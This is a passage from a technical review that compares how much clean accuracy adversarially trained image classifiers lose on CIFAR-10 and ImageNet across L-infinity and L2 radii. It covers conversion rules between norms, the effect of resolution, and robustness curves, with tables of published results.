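| Input values | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L-infinity radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 |
| Robust models that use extra data | 26.5% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
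| Typical architectures | WideResNet | WideResNet | ResNet, ConvNeXt, transformers |

Halving the radius should reduce the drop in accuracy on ImageNet, but the harder task may increase it. Two drops of about 8 points could therefore result from different combinations of causes, so their similarity is not evidence that resolution has no effect.

A percentage point of accuracy is also a different fraction of the baseline error on each dataset. With the typical exact-match baselines, adversarial training roughly triples the error rate on CIFAR-10, from about 4% to 12%, but raises it by about half on ImageNet, from about 17% to 25%. The relative increase in error is therefore much larger on CIFAR-10, even though comparing the radii and the accuracy losses in points would lead to a different conclusion.

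The training recipe alone can change the loss in clean accuracy by as much as the average loss. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T at 4/255 on ImageNet and reached a clean accuracy of 64.0% from random initial weights with basic augmentation. Starting from an ordinarily trained network raised it to 69.4%, adding heavier augmentation raised it to 71.0%, and extending training from 50 to 300 epochs raised it to 72.4%. Together these changes added 8.4 points of clean accuracy, and robust accuracy also rose at every step, from 37.1% to 48.6%.

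Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, made much less difference, raising clean accuracy by 0.6 points or less. The attack used in training also matters. At the same radius, ConvNeXt-T reached 72.8% clean and 45.4% robust accuracy when trained with an ordinary two-step PGD attack, and 71.0% and 46.5% when trained with a stronger two-step attack.

Networks that differ in architecture usually differ in training recipe too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) covers four ImageNet networks, all trained at 224 pixels and a radius of 4/255 with three-step PGD. Clean accuracy ranged from 71.0% for a ResNet-101 to 79.7% for Swin-L, a large transformer. But the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the others, so architecture alone cannot explain the range.

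### What 8/255 costs on ImageNet

Some researchers have also trained ImageNet networks at the CIFAR-10 radius. The table takes their results from Singh and colleagues and the ordinary accuracies from several sources. The ResNet-50 baseline comes from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), and the XCiT baselines come from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). For the networks with convolutional stems, the table gives the range of ordinary accuracies among networks of similar size.

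| Network | Ordinary training | 4/255 | 8/255 | Cost at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 65.9% | 54.9% | 20.9 |
| XCiT-S | 80.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 16.9 |
| XCiT-L | 82.7% | 73.8% | 69.2% | 13.5 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 79.2–80.9% | 72.6% | 67.5% | 11.7–13.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 79.2–80.9% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 10.6–12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 81.6–82.6% | 75.3% | 71.7% | 9.9–10.9 |

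Doubling the radius to 8/255 roughly doubled the drop in clean accuracy for the ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, which were both trained at that radius from the start. Singh and colleagues took networks with convolutional stems that were already trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255 for 25 more passes through the data. This increased the drop by only 4 or 5 points. The fine-tuned networks were also no less robust. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B had a robust accuracy of 33.2%, against 19.7% for the ResNet-50.

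A model can gain much of its robustness at 8/255 from training at a smaller radius. When tested at 8/255, a ConvNeXt-B trained for longer at 4/255 came within 3 points of the robust accuracy of one fine-tuned at 8/255. Models with similar robust accuracy at 8/255 can therefore lose quite different amounts of clean accuracy.

All the costs at 8/255 in the table exceed the CIFAR-10 average of 7.92 points at the same radius. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B allows a closer comparison. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.55%, which is 6.0 points below the best on record for any ordinary network, so its cost there is unlikely to exceed 6 points. On ImageNet, its cost at the same radius is 10 or 11 points. The smaller ConvNeXt-T has a cost of at most 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and at least 10.6 on ImageNet.

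The accuracy loss looks larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 when both use the same radius, but similar when each uses its customary radius. The extra loss on ImageNet may come as much from the finer distinctions among its 1,000 classes as from its additional pixels.

### How the cost rises on CIFAR-10

*SORA* (2026) is a paper on fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using very few attack steps. It gives CIFAR-10 results at four radii for its own method and three others. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack.

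| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points with SORA and N-FGSM. On ImageNet, the same increase lowers it by 11.0 points for the ResNet-50, 8.8 for XCiT-S and 3.6 for ConvNeXt-B. The ImageNet drops fall on both sides of the CIFAR-10 figure, so neither dataset has a consistently steeper drop. The drop varies more between recipes within ImageNet than between the two datasets.

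Clean accuracy at a stated training radius can also be high because training failed to make the network robust. At 16/255, MultiGrad's clean accuracy of 74.9% is well above SORA's, but its robust accuracy is zero. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. ATAS shows a milder version of the problem at 8/255, where its clean accuracy is 7 points higher than SORA's and its robust accuracy is 7 points lower. Two networks' drops in clean accuracy can be compared only if both networks became robust at the radius in question.

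### L2 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Klabunde and colleagues trained networks against L2 attacks at several radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used networks released by Salman and colleagues and trained the missing ones with the same recipe. They were studying whether robust networks resemble one another, but their appendix gives the clean accuracy at each radius.

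The training recipe was nearly the same throughout, with 90 passes through the training data and three attack steps. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 79.00% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it had 77.16% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 74.30% at 1 and 69.88% at 3. The drop at 0.5 was 1.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture fell 11.3 points at that radius, from 90.03% to 78.73%.

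Three architectures have results at every radius on all three datasets: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The table gives their average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | – | 12.2 | 13.3 |

At a radius of 0.5, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is five times the loss on ImageNet-100. If the radius is scaled with side length, though, 3.0 at 224 pixels corresponds to 0.43 at 32 pixels. Interpolating between the CIFAR-10 results at 0.25 and 0.5 gives an average loss of about 8.7 points at 0.43, compared with 12.2 on ImageNet-100 and 13.3 on ImageNet at 3.0. With this scaling, the loss is slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as it is in the L-infinity comparison at equal radii.

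For ResNet-50 alone, the scaled drops in accuracy are almost identical, at 9.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 on ImageNet-100. This is probably a coincidence, since the drops for VGG-16 are 7.3 and 16.1 points.

The CIFAR-10 side of this comparison is weak. With ordinary training, Wide ResNet-50-2 reached only 83.31% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points less than the much smaller ResNet-18, so the training recipe did not suit it. At an L2 radius of 0.5, MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network had 12 points higher clean accuracy than this ResNet-50. In *VanillaBench*, the average accuracy cost at that radius is 4.04 points for exact matches. With a better recipe for CIFAR-10, the scaled cost on ImageNet would exceed the CIFAR-10 cost by even more.

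The amount of training also differs for the same number of passes, since a network trains on 4.5 million images in ninety passes over CIFAR-10 and about 115 million in ninety passes over ImageNet. Some other entries are irregular. For example, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 81.86% at a radius of 0.25 and 90.30% at 0.5, although a larger radius should not improve clean accuracy.

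The two ImageNet columns are more informative because they have the same resolution and training procedure. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100, but their accuracy costs are similar at most radii. CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but its L-infinity accuracy cost is much higher. It has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, whereas picking 100 classes from ImageNet need not change the number of images per class. A shortage of images per class may therefore explain more of the extra cost on CIFAR-100 than the number of classes does. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two comparisons use different norms and networks.

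### Networks trained above 224 pixels

Few adversarially trained classifiers take images wider than 224 pixels. One that does is ΔCLIP, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained at 336 pixels in *Double Visual Defense*. ΔCLIP is a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. It can then classify an image by finding the class description that fits best, which is called zero-shot classification because the network needs no training on the labelled classes.

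ΔCLIP was trained in three stages, at 112, 224 and 336 pixels, with two, three and four attack steps respectively. At 336 pixels, it reached 74.8% zero-shot clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. OpenAI's ordinary CLIP reached 76.6% and 0% at the same resolution.

The difference of 1.8 points in clean accuracy is much smaller than the drops at 224 pixels, but it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. ΔCLIP is larger than OpenAI's network and was trained on different images, with partly synthetic captions. A network of the same size, trained on the same data without adversarial training, might have been more accurate than 76.6%.

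The difference also depends heavily on the test images:

| Test set | OpenAI CLIP, 336 pixels | ΔCLIP, 336 pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | −1.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 70.9% | 66.7% | −4.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 71.7% | 63.3% | −8.4 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 77.5% | 46.1% | −31.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 89.1% | 91.3% | +2.2 |
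| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 68.3% | +7.3 |

The accuracy difference between these two networks depends on the test images, with a gain on sketches and a loss of 31 points on hard photographs. Both changes could reflect differences in training data as well as robustness.

Wang and colleagues also list robust encoders that start from OpenAI's weights, which allows a closer comparison. FARE fine-tunes a CLIP network on ImageNet pictures without their labels. The original network had a clean accuracy of 75.5%. FARE's two versions had clean accuracies of 74.5% and 70.8%, and robust accuracies of 17.4% and 35.4% at 4/255. The more robust version lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy.

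TeCoA also uses the ImageNet labels. Its less robust version had a clean accuracy of 80.1%, 4.6 points above the original, because it was trained on the same classes it was tested on. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8% to 32.5%, so adversarial training did not improve the network in general.

None of these results shows how the loss of clean accuracy from robust training changes above 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues' robust networks gained clean accuracy when test images were moderately enlarged, but an ordinary network may gain too. Measuring the loss at each image size requires testing both kinds of network.

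### An experiment to isolate resolution

The experiment needs one set of photographs that are originally at least 256 pixels on a side. Researchers would shrink them by block averaging to 128, 64 and 32 pixels on a side, so that the classes, labels and number of training images stay the same. At each size they would train an ordinary network and several adversarially trained ones with the same recipe, then attack each adversarially trained network at its own training radius. The table shows a possible set of radii.

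| Image side (pixels) | L-infinity | L2, fixed | L2, scaled with side length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 4/255 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 4/255 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 4/255 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

With a fixed L-infinity radius, the gap in clean accuracy between an ordinary network and a robust one could grow with resolution simply because the ordinary network gains more from the added detail, so researchers should report both accuracies as well as the gap. With a fixed L2 radius, the limit on visible changes becomes eight times tighter as image width grows from 32 to 256 pixels, and the gap should shrink. Scaling the L2 radius with image width removes this effect, and any remaining trend would have to come from the detail in the pictures or from training.

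A second version of the experiment would separate those two causes by enlarging the 32-pixel pictures by copying pixels, which adds no detail. If the accuracy loss also rose for these pictures, the extra input values would be the cause, because the task would be unchanged. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no such rise on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, but only at very small radii.

One training recipe may not suit every image size equally, as the weak CIFAR-10 baselines of Klabunde and colleagues illustrate. Each network should process a similar portion of the picture at every size, and the learning rate may need separate tuning. The comparison also needs several architectures. In the 2026 experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the most robust network for identifying image generators was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels and an EfficientNet at 256. At 400 pixels it was a CLIP network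 protected by JPEG compression instead of adversarial training. A researcher who tested only MobileNet could have mistaken its weakness at high resolution for a general effect.

The test set must be large enough to detect small differences in the drop in accuracy between image sizes. Comparing the drops at two sizes involves four measured accuracies, two at each size. If each is near 75% and the errors are independent, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.9 points with 10,000 test images and 0.4 with 50,000. Using the same photographs at every size should reduce the standard error further, because an image that is hard to classify at one size is often hard at another. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much of a difference comes from chance in training.

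## Can accuracy costs of L-infinity and L2 training be compared?

On CIFAR-10, L2 training at the usual radius of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy about half as much as L-infinity training at the usual radius of 8/255. But this L2 radius is a weaker requirement, so the result does not show that L2 robustness can be achieved with a smaller loss of accuracy than equally demanding L-infinity robustness. On ImageNet, where the usual L2 radius is larger relative to the L-infinity one, both kinds of training lower clean accuracy by about the same amount.

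### The L2 models in VanillaBench

Bunzel took 20 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench tests at an L2 radius of 0.5 and compared them with the same kinds of baseline used for the L-infinity models. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 20 | 98 |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.79% | 87.49% |
| Average robust accuracy | 76.36% | 53.44% |
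| Average cost against matched architecture | 3.50 | 7.59 |
| Average cost, exact matches only | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.92 (41 models) |

All the main conversion rules turn 8/255 into an L2 radius larger than 0.5. Only copying the number across unchanged would make 0.5 the stronger requirement, and the resulting L2 radius of 0.031 lets an attacker change a single value by eight brightness levels and nothing else. Average robust accuracy is also 23 points higher on the L2 test, which suggests that it is easier. Bunzel likewise calls the L2 attack the weaker threat.

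A few L2 models appear to lose no clean accuracy. The most robust of these uses MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. Its clean accuracy of 95.51% is 0.17 points above its baseline, and another L2 model is 0.40 points above its own. However, both baselines are proxies, and all nine models with exactly matched baselines lost at least 0.84 points. The MeanSparse model is also 4.0 points below the best ordinary network on record.

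The averages also cover different networks in the two norms. Among the ten most robust models in each norm, clean accuracy is almost identical, at 93.80% for L2 and 93.65% for L-infinity. The top ten make up half of the L2 models but only about a tenth of the L-infinity models, so the L-infinity group may contain better networks. The best L-infinity MeanSparse model is a WideResNet-94-16 with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the best L2 MeanSparse model is the smaller WideResNet-70-16.

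### Pairs that differ only in the norm

Croce and Hein make a better comparison in their 2022 paper. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 in both norms, using one recipe for each architecture. They also tested pairs of networks from MadryLab and from Gowal and colleagues, who used extra training images for both of theirs.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at L-infinity 8/255 | Robust at L2 0.5 |
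|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-18 | L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | L-infinity | 88.7% | 50.9% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | L2 | 91.5% | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | L-infinity | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
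| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | L2 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% |

The L2 networks have 2.8 to 5.6 points more clean accuracy than the L-infinity networks. With ordinary training, the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet-28-10 both reach 94.4%. L-infinity training therefore lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by 10.4 points, and L2 training lowers it by 5.5. For the WideResNet-28-10, the drops are 11.8 and 6.2 points. The L-infinity drop is 1.9 times the L2 drop in both cases, almost the same ratio as between the exact matches in *VanillaBench*. The difference between the norms therefore remains when the architecture and recipe are the same.

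The L2-trained networks have higher clean accuracy than the L-infinity-trained ones but are much less robust to L-infinity perturbations. Their robust accuracy is 16 to 23 points lower at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and only 9 to 15 points higher at an L2 radius of 0.5.

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 networks in the other norm for only three passes through the training data. As expected, switching from L-infinity to L2 raised clean accuracy, from 90.7% to 92.8%, and switching from L2 to L-infinity lowered it, from 94.1% to 92.3%.

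On ImageNet, L2 training does not have the same advantage. Salman and colleagues trained three architectures with one recipe at both customary radii, which gives these costs in percentage points:

| Network | L2, 3.0 | L-infinity, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 10.1 | 8.6 |

L2 training lowers accuracy more than L-infinity training does for the two larger networks. The difference between the datasets could come from the customary radii, which make the L2 attack relatively weaker on CIFAR-10.

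### A common unit for small radii

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether results in the two norms agree when radii are expressed in a common unit. They matched radii by equal change per value, multiplying the L-infinity radius by √*d* to get the L2 radius. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers at many strengths of adversarial training. Some networks trained on one-step attacks in either norm, some on seven-step PGD attacks, and some with a direct penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the loss gradient.

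After rescaling, the curves for L2 and L-infinity training almost coincided, with nearly the same clean accuracy and nearly the same vulnerability to an L-infinity attack at matching radii. The curves looked essentially the same when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used an L2 limit for the attack instead.

They attribute the agreement to the gradient, whose L1 norm was almost exactly proportional to its L2 norm across the networks, so training that reduced one also reduced the other. This proportionality would follow if the gradient's entries were uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance.

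The text gives the horizontal axis as ε*d*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where ε is the training radius, but this does not fit the rule. Under the rule, an L2 radius must be divided by √*d* to get the matching L-infinity radius. Multiplying it by √*d* instead would put matching CIFAR-10 networks a factor of 3,072 apart. An exponent of −1/*p* would fit the rule. So would 1/*q*, with 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, because it multiplies L2 radii by √*d* and L-infinity radii by *d*. The curves could hardly coincide unless the plots use one of these two scalings, so the error is probably only in the text.

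The experiment covers a narrow range of radii. The L-infinity attack could change each value by up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3/255, which is about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The matching L2 radius is 0.28. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues judge the match from the plots without measuring it. Their rule differs by only 20% from the equal-harm rule for a normally distributed gradient, and that difference may be too small to see in the plots.

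At larger radii, the same unit, change per value, does not correctly predict how much L1 training lowers accuracy. Croce and Hein also trained the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet-28-10 at an L1 radius of 12. If an attacker spreads the full radius evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 1.0/255 in L1, 2.3/255 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. L1 training should therefore lower accuracy the least, but it lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for L2, and the WideResNet-28-10's by 10.7, compared with 6.2. The calculation does not account for the L1 attacker's ability to concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

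### L2 radii with the same cost

With networks trained at many radii, one can find the L2 radius that lowers accuracy as much as a given L-infinity radius. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5 and five L-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

At an L-infinity radius of 4/255, their ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 63.86%. The L2 networks had 70.43% at a radius of 1 and 62.83% at 3, and linear interpolation between these two results gives 63.86% at a radius of 2.73. The table gives radii calculated in this way, with the constant *c* from the conversion formula ε₂ = *c*√*d* ε∞ in brackets.

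| L-infinity radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.42 (0.55) | 0.35 (0.47) | 0.34 (0.45) |
| 1/255 | 0.82 (0.54) | 0.70 (0.46) | 0.64 (0.42) |
| 2/255 | 1.58 (0.52) | 1.35 (0.44) | 1.33 (0.44) |
| 4/255 | 3.17 (0.52) | 2.73 (0.45) | 2.54 (0.42) |

The two ResNets had lower clean accuracy when trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 than at an L2 radius of 5, the largest that Salman and colleagues tried, so their matching L2 radii are above 5. The Wide ResNet-50-2 had a clean accuracy of 60.82% at 8/255 and 60.94% at an L2 radius of 5, which gives *c* = 0.41.

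Within each architecture, *c* hardly changes over an eightfold range of radii. It differs more between architectures, averaging 0.53 for the ResNet-18 and 0.43 for the Wide ResNet-50-2. The equal-volume constant of 0.484 lies between these averages. The constants for equal harm with a normally distributed gradient (0.798) and for equal change per value (1) both give L2 radii that reduce accuracy far more. The agreement with equal volume may be a coincidence, because an attacker's success does not depend on the volume of the ball. Under the equal-harm rule, values of *c* from 0.42 to 0.55 would correspond to a gradient spread evenly over 17% to 30% of the input values.

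The interpolation adds some error because there are no L2 results for radii between 1 and 3, and accuracy falls faster at small radii than at large ones. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale instead lowers the matching radii in this range by 5% to 13%. Salman and colleagues list only the networks' clean accuracy, so the comparison also assumes that training made all of them robust. The networks date from 2020, and newer architectures and training recipes may give different matching radii.

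For CIFAR-10, the same-recipe pairs allow a rougher estimate. In the L2 experiments of Klabunde and colleagues, doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 doubled the average accuracy drop. If the drop for Croce and Hein's networks also grows in proportion to the radius, L2 training would match the drop from L-infinity training at 8/255 when the L2 radius is about 0.95, which gives *c* = 0.55. This radius is between the equal-volume radius of 0.84 and the 0.98 from the formula of Wong and colleagues. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of proportional growth because the pairs include only one L2 radius for each architecture.

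### Is matching by cost circular?

One objection to matching radii by accuracy loss is that it assumes the answer. If a researcher chooses the L2 radius at which L2 and L-infinity training reduce accuracy equally, the result cannot show which reduces it more.

For each of Salman and colleagues' three architectures, the value of *c* from the 4/255 result still predicts the clean accuracy at 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255 to within 0.2 points. The matching procedure does not guarantee this agreement. The loss of clean accuracy therefore grows in almost the same way in the two norms, apart from a constant factor in the radius. A factor taken from one architecture can be inaccurate for another. Using the ResNet-50's value for the ResNet-18 at 4/255 gives an error of 1.9 points.

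To compare how much L-infinity and L2 training lower accuracy, a researcher has to match the radii by something other than the drop in accuracy. For the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, L-infinity training at 4/255 lowers accuracy by 11.9 points. The table shows the drop for L2 training under each matching rule, again by interpolation.

| Matching rule | L2 radius | L2 cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
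| Same number | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| Ratio of the customary CIFAR-10 radii | 1.75 | 8.2 |
| Equal volume | 2.95 | 12.8 |
| Formula of Wong and colleagues | 3.43 | 14.4 |
| Equal harm, normally distributed gradient | 4.86 | 19.2 |
| Equal change per value | 6.09 | more than 19.7 |

Whether L2 or L-infinity training loses more accuracy depends entirely on the rule. L2 training loses less at the CIFAR-10 ratio, slightly more at equal volume, and much more under the last two rules. Every row uses the same data, so more accurate measurements would not settle the question. A researcher needs a reason to prefer one rule, such as a particular attacker or a limit on visible change.

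Equal clean accuracy is more useful as a control when comparing how much robustness each norm provides. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning on ImageNet comes close to this comparison. They took networks trained at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, trained them for one more pass at an L2 radius of 2, and tested them at both radii. The table gives the accuracy percentages before and after the extra pass.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust at L-infinity 4/255 | Robust at L2 2 |
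|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 29.8 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 41.5 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 → 66.5 | 35.6 → 31.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 → 71.5 | 41.7 → 35.9 | 45.3 → 51.4 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed for the first two networks. The ResNet-50 lost 4.3 points of L-infinity robustness and gained 23.8 points of L2 robustness. DeiT-S lost about as much L-infinity robustness but gained only 6.0 points of L2 robustness. At equal clean accuracy, the choice of norm matters much more for the ResNet-50 than for DeiT-S. These results also limit how widely Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that the training norm makes little difference applies, since it came from much smaller networks and weaker attacks.

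The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the fine-tuned networks had an extra pass of training. One pass may also be too short for clean accuracy to settle. In a related experiment, Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L2-trained ResNet-50 on L1 and L-infinity attacks, and its clean accuracy was 56.7% after one pass and 57.4% after three.

### Reporting whole curves

Göpfert and colleagues propose reporting a network's robustness at every radius instead of one. For a classifier *f* and an image *x* with label *y*, their robustness curve is

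$$r(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big).$$

The error rate at radius ε is the share of images that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong within that radius. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary error rate, so the start of the curve shows clean accuracy and the rest shows how fast accuracy falls as ε grows. A related margin curve counts the images whose predicted label can change, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

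For a linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the curve along the radius axis, so one conversion factor matches the two norms at every radius. Göpfert and colleagues show that this can fail when the boundary is curved. Their classifier compares the square of its first input with its second input, so its boundary is a parabola. They place all the data at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, so the L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a radius of 1. The L-infinity distances of the same points vary between 0.71 and 1, so the L-infinity curve rises in steps and no single conversion factor can make the two curves match.

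They also conclude that robustness in L-infinity is enough to show robustness in any other L*p* norm. The inequality they give for this is reversed, but the conclusion holds if both radii are the same number. That makes the L2 radius too small to be useful for images.

Measuring such curves for deep networks takes more work than testing at one radius, and Göpfert and colleagues left it for future research. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a binary search over the radius to draw curves for defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each radius in the search requires a new attack, which takes 20 steps if the attacker knows the network and 10 if the attack comes from another network.

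Croce and Hein instead used FAB, an attack from AutoAttack that searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation. A single run gives a distance for each image, and the share of images with distances above ε is the measured robust accuracy at ε. With either method, the measured value is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on the training radius, so comparing the loss between norms requires clean accuracy for a series of networks trained at different radii in each norm, as in the tables of Salman and colleagues. A single robustness curve is not enough, because it describes one network at many test radii. Ideally, each network would also have robustness curves in both norms, so that readers could apply whichever conversion rule they preferred without new experiments.

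Training such a series takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues' design uses 14 adversarially trained networks and one ordinary network for each architecture. With three attack steps, each batch of images takes about four times the usual computation, so the series takes roughly as much as 57 ordinary training runs. Using fewer radii would reduce the computation but leave larger gaps for interpolation, such as the one between L2 radii of 1 and 3.

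Even with curves, a researcher needs a conversion rule to say which norm's training reduces clean accuracy less at a given attack strength. The only exception would be if a network trained in one norm were at least as accurate on clean images, and at least as robust in both norms, as a network trained in the other. None of the same-recipe CIFAR-10 pairs meets this condition, because each network was more robust than its partner in the norm it was trained on.
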